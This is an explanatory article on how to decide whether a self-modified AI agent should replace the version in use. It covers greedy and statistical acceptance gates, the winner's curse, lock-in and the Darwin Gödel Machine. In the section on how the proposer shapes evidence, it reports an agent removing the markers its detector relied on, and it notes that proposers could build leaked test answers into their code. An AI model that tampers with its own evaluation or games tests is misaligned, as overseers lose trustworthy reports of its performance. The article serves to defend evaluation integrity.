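# Deciding when a self-modified AI agent is ready for deployment: acceptance policies and their failure modes

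## What is an acceptance policy for a self-modified agent?

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks in several steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. Its harness is the prompts, notes, tools and code around the model that make this possible. Some agents now propose changes to their own harness, and a few propose changes to the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. An acceptance policy is the procedure for deciding whether the changed agent should replace the one in use. A person may make the decision, or it may follow from a rule.

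Software engineers face a similar decision with every new release. The decision is harder for a self-modified agent because it often writes its own update and sometimes contributes to the tests.

### One round of self-modification

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, divide the loop into a solver that does the tasks, a proposer that writes updates and a gate that accepts or rejects them. A round starts with the agent now in use, the incumbent, which works through some tasks and leaves a record of what it did and where it failed. The proposer reads the record and produces a modified version, the candidate. Often the proposer is the incumbent itself, or a separate call to the same underlying model. Candidate and incumbent then both attempt a set of tasks, the selection set, and the gate turns the two sets of results into a decision:

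- if the gate accepts, the candidate is the incumbent of the next round;
- if the gate rejects, the old incumbent stays.

The acceptance decision should depend on the true difference between the two agents, which is the candidate's expected score over all tasks of the relevant kind minus the incumbent's. This difference can't be observed directly, because the gate has only scores on a finite sample of tasks, from models whose answers vary between runs. A greedy gate makes no allowance for this uncertainty and accepts any candidate that scores higher than the incumbent on the selection set.

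The gate is one part of the acceptance policy. The policy also specifies who chooses the tasks and who may read them, how large a lead a candidate needs, whether the agent reaches users all at once or in stages, and how to restore the old version if something goes wrong. It may require a held-out audit, which is a test on tasks that the proposer has neither seen nor chosen.

Coding agents both produce code and consist of it, so a change to their output is easily confused with a change to the agent. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to the program under repair from changes to the agent that repairs it. If an agent fixes a bug and the tests pass, that is evidence about the fix, but not about whether the lesson the agent then wrote in its notes will improve its work on later tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues,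 2026) adds the stricter requirement that "recursive" gains strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains, which repeated optimization alone does not establish.

### What an agent can change about itself

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) sorts updates into those that change the model's weights and those that change the harness, which it calls the scaffold. Researchers have built systems that edit each of the harness's several parts.

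| Part | What an update changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Standing instructions to the model | Promptbreeder evolves task prompts |
| Memory | Stored lessons from earlier work | SWE-Exp keeps lessons from successful and failed software repairs |
| Skills | Reusable procedures | Voyager accumulates executable skills that it can combine |
| Tools | Operations that the agent can call | Live-SWE-agent writes new utilities while it is still working on an issue |
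| Code | The program that runs the agent | The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own code base |
| Weights | The model itself | Self-Play SWE-RL trains the model on coding tasks through self-play |

Of the 108 methods for coding agents that Zhou and colleagues catalogue, only 14 mainly update model parameters. The rest change the agent's resources (its memory, skills, tools and context) or how it organizes its work.

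How hard it is to decide whether to accept an update depends partly on which part of the agent changes. Ren and colleagues note that harness updates are typically quicker to make and easier to reverse than weight updates. A new memory entry may influence a handful of later tasks, whereas new weights can influence all of them, which makes it hard to trace a later failure to the update that caused it. An agent that uses a change immediately has little time to gather evidence about it, as when Live-SWE-agent uses a new tool within the task that prompted it. A system that waits can test more broadly but goes without the improvement in the meantime.

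When a modification changes an agent's weights, the candidate could be either the new weights or the procedure that trained them. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a frozen checkpoint, meaning one particular set of trained weights, from the training procedure that produced it. A good result for the checkpoint does not show that the same procedure, run again with different random choices, would produce another good one. Before the test starts, whoever runs the gate has to decide which one is being considered for adoption.

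### The two errors

A gate can err by accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent (false acceptance) or by rejecting one that is better (false rejection). Definitions of false acceptance differ slightly. Wu and colleagues include accepting a candidate with exactly zero improvement, while Gao and colleagues let the user set a tolerance and count only losses at least that large. The two definitions agree when the tolerance is zero.

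When an agent is updated repeatedly, a false acceptance is usually worse than a false rejection, even if the two might be equally bad in a single decision. This is because the next update builds on whatever the gate accepted. Suppose the incumbent would solve 60% of all relevant tasks, and a candidate that would solve 55% is accepted because of a lucky sample. If the next candidate would solve 58%, a perfect gate would accept it as an improvement on the new incumbent, but the agent would still be worse than it was two rounds earlier. If the agent writes its own updates, a weaker agent may also propose worse ones. A false rejection leaves the incumbent unchanged, and the proposer may come up with the same idea again.

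Reversing a false acceptance later does not always recover the loss. Wu and colleagues point out that developers can often restore an old checkpoint, but they cannot recover the computation already spent or the updates the system would have found on a different path. Rejecting good updates also causes losses. A gate that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance, but it never improves the agent either. A low false acceptance rate therefore means little unless we also know how many good updates the gate accepted.

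### From proof to tests

Early self-modifying programs relied on a person to decide which changes to keep. Ren and colleagues recount that EURISKO, Douglas Lenat's early-1980s program for writing and revising its own problem-solving rules, depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and prune unproductive rules. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber automated part of this job with the success-story algorithm, which undid earlier self-modifications to keep long-term reward accelerating. His next proposal, which moved the decision to before the change, remains the strictest acceptance rule anyone has formulated in detail.

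Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a machine that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It begins with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. Its designers supply axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what they know about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. The axioms also cover the resources that computation uses, including those used by the proof search. The searcher generates replacement programs, each paired with an attempted proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. Once the searcher finds a valid proof, the machine switches to that program.

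In this comparison, leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search and adopting any better replacement it might later find. A proof that switching now is preferable therefore also shows that waiting for something better is not worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that each accepted change is globally optimal, given the utility function and consistent axioms. The proof also covers all later self-modifications that the present one affects. He gives a relaxed version that accepts changes that provably do not make things worse.

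The Gödel machine makes no false acceptances as long as its axioms are true, but it makes false rejections because it has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Some improvements have no proof, by the incompleteness results of the logician Kurt Gödel, after whom Schmidhuber named the machine. For others, the search runs out of time or memory before it finds one.

The second drawback applies almost in full to an agent built on a language model, because nobody has axioms that imply a new search tool will help a given model fix more bugs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a testing tool that suits one set-up but confuses an agent in another; the only practical way to find out is to try it. As Wu and colleagues put it, the difficulty is obtaining the model and the proof for changes to a complex learning system. Schmidhuber's framework already allows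 for probabilities, so randomness itself is not the obstacle.

So practical systems rely on tests, which support a weaker claim than a Gödel machine's proof, which compares the whole future with the change to the whole future without it. A test compares two agents on a chosen measure, over a sample of tasks, at one moment. Its result can be wrong about which agent does better on that measure, and even a correct result does not establish that the change will be good for later changes.

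### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues' system is the best-known example of this substitution. It keeps the idea of an agent that rewrites its own code but replaces the proof with scores on coding benchmarks. Only the harness changes, while the underlying models stay frozen. The first agent had two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that people had confirmed were solvable. A second benchmark, Polyglot, has programming tasks in several languages.

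The system keeps an archive of agents instead of a single incumbent. The archive starts with the first agent and gains at most one new agent per iteration over 80 iterations. Each iteration has four steps.

1. The system draws a parent from the archive at random, with weights that favour high scores and few existing children. The weight is 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) divided by (1 + n), where s is the agent's score as a fraction and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent at 50% with no such children has weight 0.5, and one at 20% has weight 0.05, so the weaker agent gets about a tenth as many draws. It never drops to zero.
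2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and writes up one proposed improvement as if it were a software issue.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which yields a child.
4. The child takes the benchmark. If it is valid, it enters the archive with its score.

A child agent counts as valid if it compiles and can still edit a code base, even if it scores below its parent. The policy is deliberately this permissive because a change that lowers an agent's score now may lead to better agents several generations later. The ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench include two that scored below their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. A greedy policy, which accepts only children that beat their parents, would have rejected both. Scores instead affect which agents become parents and which agent the researchers finally report as the best.

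Zhang and colleagues estimate that running one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs $350 and the whole run costs about $22,000, so they test in steps. Every new agent gets 10 tasks, enough to show whether it basically works. Those that pass get 50 more. An agent that solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, for 200 in total. They chose the 40% threshold heuristically after looking at the noise in preliminary runs. The larger sets are needed because scores on small ones are noisy. If tasks are independent, the measured score of an agent with a true success rate of 40% will typically be off by about 15 percentage points on 10 tasks, 6 on 60, and 3.5 on 200.

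The design has two weaknesses as a source of evidence. The 200 tasks include the 60 used to decide the agent's promotion, so part of its luck on those 60 carries over into the final score. All 200 also come from just three Python projects.

The best agent improved from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench and, in a separate run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Those scores reflect the models of 2024 and early 2025 and are now of historical interest, but the related comparisons remain more useful. One resembles a held-out audit, in which the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the initial agent's 20.0%. Some of the improvement was evidently general, though how much varied considerably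 with the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, which always built on the latest working agent. It finished at 23.0% on SWE-bench, barely above its starting point, which they attribute to poor self-modifications making later improvements harder. The result is suggestive, but it isn't clean evidence about gates, because this version had almost no gate (it accepted any working child, whatever its score) and they report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot. Still, it is roughly what one would expect if accepted errors last.

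### How the proposer can shape the evidence

In practice, the process that produces an update often influences the test the candidate must pass, although the discussion so far has treated that test as external. It can do so at four points.

The model that proposes a modification may see the tests used to judge it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the prompt for the diagnosing model includes the benchmark's private tests for the failed issue, so an agent could in principle raise its score by building the answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They inspected logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of it, and they cite the gains on other benchmarks and models as further reassurance. Zhou and colleagues warn more generally that researchers may use the same coding tasks to construct updates, select among candidates and report the final result, so that adaptation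 to one evaluator can look like general progress.

The proposer of an update may also write the test for it. Tool-R0, a system from the same survey, trains a task generator together with the agent that solves the tasks. The generator provides endless practice material, but its tasks are weaker as evidence for an update, because a generator with a blind spot will not set tasks that expose the same blind spot in the solver.

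The agent that proposes a change may also judge the result. ReasoningBank, a memory system, draws lessons from attempts that the agent itself has labelled as successes or failures. If the agent mistakes a failure for a success, it stores the wrong lesson and may use that lesson to judge its next attempt.

A candidate may also be able to change the code that measures it. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, where an agent removed the markers its detector relied on. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the access to test data, the decision rule and the record of past tests in a protected layer that candidates cannot edit. Their statistical guarantee holds only if candidates cannot change that layer. The boundary needs more care as designs let agents modify more of the system. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept its rules for the archive and for choosing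 parents fixed, whereas in *Hyperagents* (2026), which builds on it, the mechanism that generates self-modifications can also be modified.

These cases call for different remedies. Fresh tasks help if the proposer has merely seen the old ones. They help less if the agent grades its own answers, since it can make the same misjudgement on any task. Fresh tasks do not help at all if a candidate can rewrite the code that scores them.

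### Twenty-six against twenty-four

In an invented example, the incumbent solves 24 of the 40 tasks in the selection set (60%) and the candidate solves 26 (65%). Because both agents attempted the same tasks, we can make a paired comparison, which counts only the tasks where their results differ.

| | Candidate solves | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent solves** | 21 | 3 |
| **Incumbent fails** | 5 | 11 |

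The two agents get the same result on 32 tasks. The candidate passes 5 tasks that the incumbent failed and fails 3 that the incumbent passed. Each of those 3 failures is called a regression.

A greedy gate accepts the candidate because it has five gains and three regressions on the 40 tasks. Whether the candidate should replace the incumbent is less clear. If two of the gains had failed on a rerun, the scores would be level. The three regressions may be bad luck, or they may have a common cause, such as the proposer cutting a prompt instruction that some users depend on. The proposer may have read the tasks before it wrote the update. This may also be the first candidate that the gate has compared on these tasks, or the thirtieth.

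## Why does keeping every update that scores higher go wrong?

A greedy gate makes mistakes by chance even if the proposer does nothing to influence the test. Two equally good agents will rarely get the same score on a set of tasks, and the candidate is as likely as the incumbent to score higher.

### How often a worthless update passes

Suppose the update has no effect on the agent's true success rate, and both agents are run on the same 40-task selection set. Their results differed on 8 tasks in the invented example, so we assume they differ on each task with probability 0.2. Since neither agent is better, a difference favours the candidate half the time. On each task, the candidate therefore gains a point on the incumbent with probability 0.1, loses one with probability 0.1 and stays level with probability 0.8.

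The gate accepts if the gains outnumber the losses. By symmetry this is exactly as likely as the reverse, so

P(accept) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2.

A tie requires j gains and j losses for some j from 0 to 20:

P(tie) = Σ 40! / (j! × j! × (40 − 2j)!) × 0.1^(2j) × 0.8^(40 − 2j) ≈ 0.142.

The gate accepts with probability (1 − 0.142)/2, or about 43%. Twenty worthless proposals yield 8.6 acceptances on average, roughly nine.

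*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) derives the same formula and also measures the rate on a working agent by comparing repeat runs of an unchanged harness. Averaged over 16 versions of the harness, a greedy gate accepted an update 40% of the time even though nothing had changed between runs.

The disagreement rate of 0.2 is an assumption, and the actual rate varies widely between agents. *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, includes two identically configured runs of GPT-5 mini that had the same overall pass rate but differed on 17.3% of individual results. Results can also change when a model is set to give its most likely answer. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared an untrained model with itself under that setting, and 7.5% of its verdicts changed on a set of mathematics problems. On a larger set, with many problems near the limit of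 the model's ability, 18.9% changed. By contrast, *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 desktop tasks, with identical scores on 48 of them. On average, two of those runs would disagree about full success on 1.6% of tasks. Even at that rate, a greedy gate with 40 tasks would accept an equally good candidate about one time in five. All these figures come from rerunning an unchanged agent, and an update that rewrites the agent's instructions will usually change more answers than a rerun does.

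A larger selection set helps less than one might expect. With the disagreement rate still at 0.2, a greedy gate accepts candidates at approximately these rates:

| True difference from the incumbent | 40 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 19% | 1% |
| No difference | 43% | 48% |
| 5 points better | 70% | 99% |

Testing on more tasks makes the gate less likely to accept an update that does clear damage, but slightly more likely to accept one that has no effect, because tied scores become rarer.

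The figure of nine in twenty also assumes that both agents run afresh in every round. Many loops instead keep the same tasks and store the incumbent's score. A new candidate then has to beat the best score so far, which gets harder as lucky scores accumulate. If all versions are equally good and exact ties are rare, the first candidate has a 1/2 chance of being accepted, the second 1/3, and the twentieth 1/21, for an expected total of about 2.6 acceptances. The loop makes fewer needless changes, but its final score is the highest of 21 noisy scores, so it will still appear to show progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, therefore do not treat the number of accepted changes, or a gain on the score that guided them, as evidence that the final system is better.

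### The winner's curse

The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of whatever achieved it, because part of the reason it came first is luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose K candidates are equally good, and the measured gain of each over the incumbent contains an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. On average, the largest measured gain then exceeds the true one by

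σ × κ(K),

where κ(K) is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one candidate, 0.56 for two, 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. In the 40-task example σ is √(0.2/40), or 7.1 percentage points, so the best of four worthless candidates would appear to gain about 7 points.

In practice the errors are correlated, which reduces the effect. All four candidates face the same incumbent on the same tasks, and if the incumbent had an unlucky run, all four gains look too large together. This shared error cannot help one candidate beat another. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the overstatement becomes

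σ × √(1 − ρ) × κ(K).

At a correlation of 0.5, it falls from 7 points to about 5, and with perfect correlation it disappears. Hu and Tang (2026) found in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that the unshared part made up 44 to 60% of the error variance in their runs, so 0.5 is a reasonable guess for similar loops. The shared part averages out only if the tasks are fresh each time.

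The overstatement is even smaller when the candidates really differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. If s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects and e is the standard deviation of the unshared error, Hu and Tang's formula gives an overstatement of κ(K) × e²/√(s² + e²). With four candidates, and s and e both equal to 5 points, the winner's gain is overstated by 3.6 points on average.

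The discussion so far concerns the top-scoring candidate before the gate decides whether to accept it. Acceptance adds a second filter, which matters even when there is only one candidate. Suppose a candidate is 7.1 points worse than the incumbent, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 7.1 points. A greedy gate accepts this candidate about 16% of the time. When it does, the error in the measured gain averages 1.53 standard deviations, so the log shows an average improvement of nearly 4 points for an agent that is 7 points worse.

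In the same model, the best threshold for a single decision with independent errors is a lead of −μσ²/s², where μ is the average true effect of a proposal. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is best only if proposals have no effect on average. If the average proposal lowers the true score by 5 points and s is also 5, the candidate should lead by 10 points before it replaces the incumbent.

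### Hu and Tang's experiments

How much this matters depends on how good the proposals are, which an ordinary loop does not reveal. Hu and Tang built loops in which they could measure it. A Qwen2.5 language model with either 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote its own one-sentence instruction. In each generation, the model received its current instruction and four of its failures and wrote four new versions. The greedy gate kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 intents (Banking77) and solving grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For each task, they held out 600 items from both selection and feedback.

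In one group of runs, every candidate was scored on the 600 items, including those the gate rejected. The first rewrite of a bare instruction often helped, and on TREC, 75 to 100% of first-generation candidates were improvements. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on their incumbent, depending on the model and task, and the average effect was a loss of 0.2 to 13.5 points, so a greedy gate in these loops was mostly choosing among harmful proposals. Using a stronger model as the proposer made little difference.

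These exploratory runs were flawed because the failures shown to the proposer came from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the proposer more information. For the main study, Hu and Tang drew the failures from a separate pool, took 600 new held-out items per task and fixed five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. The study had 336 runs, with eight random seeds for each main condition. They disclose that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 runs had finished. This seems a minor departure, since the plan already specified the tests.

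The results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points, were as follows. "Excess" is the final score on the selection set minus held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Excess, 16 items | Excess, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
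| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256, although the drop on Banking77 narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect on the agent itself varied more. The larger selection set led to clearly better instructions on TREC, where there was plenty to gain. But a more accurate gate can't help much when the proposer produces few good updates. On GSM8K, no acceptance rule gained more than 3.1 points at any size, and the difference of 1.6 points was within the noise.

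Inflated scores, at least, do not seem limited to weak models with poor starting instructions. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction, loops with 16 validation items reported gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77 in the four planned runs per task, while held-out accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. GEPA, a prompt optimizer that searches over instructions automatically, also reported an inflated gain with 16 validation items: 18.8 points on Banking77, when the real improvement was 1.2. Hu and Tang did not test agents that work in several steps or write code, and their largest proposer had 27 billion parameters, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to stronger systems.

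### Lock-in

If a candidate becomes the incumbent through a lucky score and the loop keeps using the same tasks, later candidates have to beat that inflated score. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. In their exploratory runs, 61% of first-generation candidates scored above the incumbent on the selection set, but only 1.7% did in generations 11 to 20. The share that beat the incumbent on held-out items fell less, from 50% to 16%. But most of the held-out improvements in those later generations were smaller than the measurement error, so it is unclear how many real gains the loop missed.

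Lock-in may even be useful when most proposals are harmful, because an incumbent with an inflated score is harder to beat, which makes a greedy gate stricter than its rule suggests. In a small comparison on TREC with three seeds, Hu and Tang removed this effect by drawing fresh selection items in every generation. The loop then accepted 33 changes instead of 16, but its final held-out gain was 14.4 points instead of 21.3. This is weak evidence, since the comparison was exploratory and the loop also had fewer valid candidates to choose from when it used fresh items. Still, it suggests that fresh tasks alone may not repair a greedy gate.

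Lock-in might also explain their most surprising result, that stricter rules did not help. They tested three alternatives in the main study:

- a gate that discounts measured gains using results from an earlier pilot;
- a gate that picks the best candidate on half the items and requires it to win on the other half;
- a standard significance test on the paired results.

With 16 items, the pilot-based gate ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average (95% interval −4.3 to +0.1), and the split-half gate ended 1.6 points below. The significance test missed 7.4 points of real improvement on TREC with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger. The pilot-based gate had looked better than greedy acceptance in single decisions on fresh items, where the average greedy decision with 16 items made the agent slightly worse, but it lost that advantage over a whole run on reused items. Hu and Tang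 say lock-in may be the reason, but they did not isolate it as the cause.

### Three separate costs

An inflated score, a needless change and a real decline are separate costs, and the evidence for them is not equally strong.

The inflated score is the best documented problem. It occurs even when the agent has improved, as on TREC, and it misleads anyone who uses the loop's own log to decide whether to continue or deploy. Correcting it takes fairly little extra scoring. Hu and Tang scored the first and the latest instruction on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7 for loops with 16 selection items. An error of nearly 6 points is still too large to confirm a small improvement. Careful benchmarking of coding agents has a similar limit. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found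 in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which single run they used, and they warn that reported gains of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

A greedy gate is nearly certain to accept needless changes if it runs for long and each comparison has fresh noise. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal for a stricter gate, tested greedy loops with 40 selection items where no real gain was available. The loops accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of those showed no improvement in a separate audit. Even if the success rate stays level, each change can introduce regressions, and when something fails later, someone has to work out which change caused it.

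In theory, if every proposal is harmful and the tasks are fresh in each round, a greedy loop gets steadily worse while reporting a gain at every step. Decline is less predictable in practice. ZayxShawn's weakest model lost 4.9 points, but the strongest lost nothing. Hu and Tang saw a decline on Banking77 in their exploratory runs and predicted it for the main study, but it did not appear there. Individual false acceptances were still common. Across their four main settings, 19 of the 69 changes accepted using 16 items lowered the measured score on the held-out items, as did 49 of the 150 accepted using 256 items. Many of these losses were too small to distinguish from zero, and a few large early gains outweighed them.

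### The case for greedy gates

A stricter gate has to reject some real improvements, and it can reject most of the small ones. So and colleagues tested an edit that truly raised success by 7.5 points. On 40 tasks, greedy acceptance passed it 96% of the time, while a paired significance test passed it 8% of the time. That is close to the best case for a greedy gate, since 96% is about what one would expect from an edit that fixes some tasks and breaks none. A greedy gate will more often miss an update that fixes some tasks and breaks others, as in the earlier calculation, where it accepted a 5-point improvement 70% of the time. It will still accept many gains that a cautious gate would miss. Greedy acceptance may well be the better choice when false acceptances are easy to reverse and good proposals are common, as they were in the first generation on TREC.

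Some searches also need weak intermediate versions, as Zhang and colleagues found with the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive. This is an argument for permissive acceptance in general, because even a greedy gate would reject many of these versions. Gates designed to filter out noise, such as PACE and SAGE, would reject even more.

An archive can keep a weak agent without deploying it. A developer can let the search retain almost any agent that runs, but require much stronger evidence before a candidate replaces the version in use. Hu and Tang's comparison of acceptance rules applies mainly to the search, since it measures where a loop ends up after many rounds. Deployment is a decision about one candidate, and a greedy gate's 43% chance of accepting a worthless update is hard to defend there.

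## Which statistical tests separate real improvements from luck?

A statistical gate accepts a candidate only if one with no real improvement would rarely do as well. Some of the gates proposed for self-modifying agents limit the error in a single decision, and others limit the errors over a whole run. All of these gates reject some real improvements.

### The exact paired test

The simplest of these gates uses a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It works on the results of a paired comparison. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each task on which their results differ is at most as likely to be a gain as a regression. The number of gains among m differing tasks then behaves at best like the number of heads in m tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of at least as many heads as the candidate has gains:

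p = P(at least w heads in m tosses).

For the candidate with five gains and three regressions, the p-value is (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256, or about 0.36. A candidate no better than the current agent would do at least this well more than a third of the time. Eight gains and no regressions give 1/256, or about 0.004. A gate with a 5% error level would also accept seven gains and one regression (p = 0.035), but not six and two (p = 0.145). With fewer than five differing tasks, it can't accept any candidate, because even four gains and no regressions give a p-value of 0.0625.

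We can compare this gate with the greedy one under the earlier assumption that the agents differ on 20% of tasks. The exact test accepts candidates at approximately these rates:

| True difference from the incumbent | 40 tasks | 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| No difference | 2% | 4% |
| 5 points better | 9% | 70% |

On 40 tasks, the test cuts the acceptance of worthless candidates from 43% to 2%. This is below the 5% limit because the counts are whole numbers, so the test can rarely reach the limit exactly. But the test also cuts the acceptance of a real 5-point improvement from 70% to 9%. A paired test showed the same weakness when it passed the 7.5-point edit from So et al. only 8% of the time. An edit of that size typically fixes three tasks out of 40, and three gains without a regression have a p-value of 0.125, which is above the 0.05 threshold.

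The calculation is valid only if the tasks are a fair sample of the relevant kind and their results are independent. It also depends on whoever runs the gate fixing the number of tasks in advance and looking at the result only once.

### SAGE and the cost of regressions

McNemar's test gives a gain and a regression equal weight. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that breaking a task the agent already handles is worse than failing to fix a new one. Their agents improve by editing a skill document, which is a file of instructions for a kind of task, while the model stays fixed. An edit with w gains and ℓ regressions has to meet three conditions:

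- w − λℓ is positive, where the weight λ is at least 1;
- the p-value of a weighted paired test is below the error level α;
- the edit breaks no more than a fraction τ of the tasks the incumbent solved.

The weight changes the coin in McNemar's test. An edit is worth having only if a gain is more than λ times as likely as a regression, which means that gains must make up more than λ/(1 + λ) of all differences. The test therefore asks how often a coin that lands heads with probability λ/(1 + λ) would produce at least w heads in w + ℓ tosses. (The published formula has "more than w", but only "at least w" fits the paper's remark that p is 1 when no tasks differ.)

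With λ = 2, the coin lands heads two thirds of the time. Eight gains and no regressions still pass at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.039, but seven gains and one regression now fail because their p-value rises from 0.035 to 0.195. The cap is a separate safeguard. The candidate with five gains and three regressions broke 3 of the 24 tasks the incumbent solved, or 12.5%, so a cap of 10% would exclude it even if it had far more gains. With λ, α and τ all set to 1, the gate is greedy.

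Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with a greedy gate, using four language models on five benchmarks. In each of the 20 settings, both methods used the same optimizer to propose edits, the same number of proposals and the same amount of computation. SAGE had a lower regression rate in 19 settings and the same rate in the other. On OfficeQA, a set of questions about U.S. Treasury Bulletins, the edits accepted by the greedy gate broke 39 to 46% of the tasks the agent had solved, while those accepted by SAGE broke none. SAGE also had a higher final score in every setting, by 8.7 points on average.

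Wang and colleagues tuned λ, α and τ on held-out data but don't report the values they chose, error bars or the number of runs, which makes these results hard to interpret. They do say that the guarantee covers one comparison at a time. Since the loop reuses its validation tasks, SAGE doesn't control the error rate over a run.

### PACE and the freedom to stop early

McNemar's test is not valid when evaluators check the results as they come in and stop once they look convincing, which they may want to do because running an agent on hundreds of tasks is expensive. Someone who recalculates the p-value after every task, and accepts the candidate as soon as the value falls below 0.05, has many chances to mistake luck for improvement. With an unlimited supply of tasks, this procedure would eventually accept any candidate that was only as good as the incumbent.

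PACE, ZayxShawn's gate, solves the problem by treating the test as a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth E of 1 and stakes a fixed fraction b of it on each differing task being a gain:

- after a gain, E is multiplied by 1 + b;
- after a regression, E is multiplied by 1 − b.

It accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, and rejects it if the tasks run out first. With a 5% error level, E has to reach 20.

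If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, so E cannot grow on average. Suppose the gate stops when E reaches 20, which happens with probability P. The final average of E is then at least 20 × P. Since that average cannot exceed the starting value of 1, P is at most 1/20. This result, Ville's inequality, bounds the chance that E ever reaches 20, so the gate can check after every task without its error rate exceeding 5%.

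ZayxShawn uses b = 0.5, so each gain multiplies the wealth E by 1.5 and each regression halves it. Seven straight gains bring E to 17.1, and an eighth brings it to 25.6, which is enough to accept the change. Five gains and three regressions leave E at 1.5⁵ × 0.5³ = 0.95, slightly below where it started. Because PACE allows stopping early, it needs more gains than McNemar's test, which needs only five in a row. After one regression, PACE needs ten gains and McNemar's test needs seven.

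The size of the bet matters a lot for small improvements. With b = 0.5, wealth tends to grow only if gains make up more than 63% of the differences. In the example of a 5-point improvement with 20% disagreement, the share is 62.5%, so wealth tends to shrink slightly. It can still reach 20 after a run of gains, but PACE would fail to accept about one such candidate in seven even with unlimited tasks, because the bets are too large for such a small advantage. A bet of 0.25 is best here, but wealth growing at its typical rate would still need about 95 differing tasks, or 475 tasks in all, to reach 20. Because the size of the improvement is unknown in advance, Wu and colleagues run several bet sizes side by side and use their average wealth.

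ZayxShawn tested PACE on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which revised their own prompts. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. In five runs with each of two models, PACE accepted only that change. The greedy gate accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42% of them showed no improvement in a separate audit. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, scores rose 57 points under both gates. With the larger model, they rose 74 points under PACE and 54 under the greedy gate, but the greedy results varied so much between runs that ZayxShawn doesn't claim the averages differ. Early stopping also reduced the number of test problems by about 18%.

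An improvement of 57 points is easy to detect, and a paired test with a fixed number of tasks did as well as PACE. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, so that removing it gained only 18 points, PACE captured 14 of them. In the runs where no real gain was available, which had only three seeds per model, PACE accepted fewer than one change per run on average, and accuracy stayed within about a point of where it began. These results are evidence that the test behaves as the theory predicts, but they come from a single author using small models and short prompts. They give little indication of how often PACE would detect the modest improvements that a capable agent might make to its own code.

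### Errors over a whole run

A gate that tests 100 worthless candidates at the 5% level can accept five of them on average. If the tests are independent and each uses its full 5%, the chance of at least one false acceptance is over 99%. ZayxShawn states that PACE limits the error for each candidate, not for the whole run.

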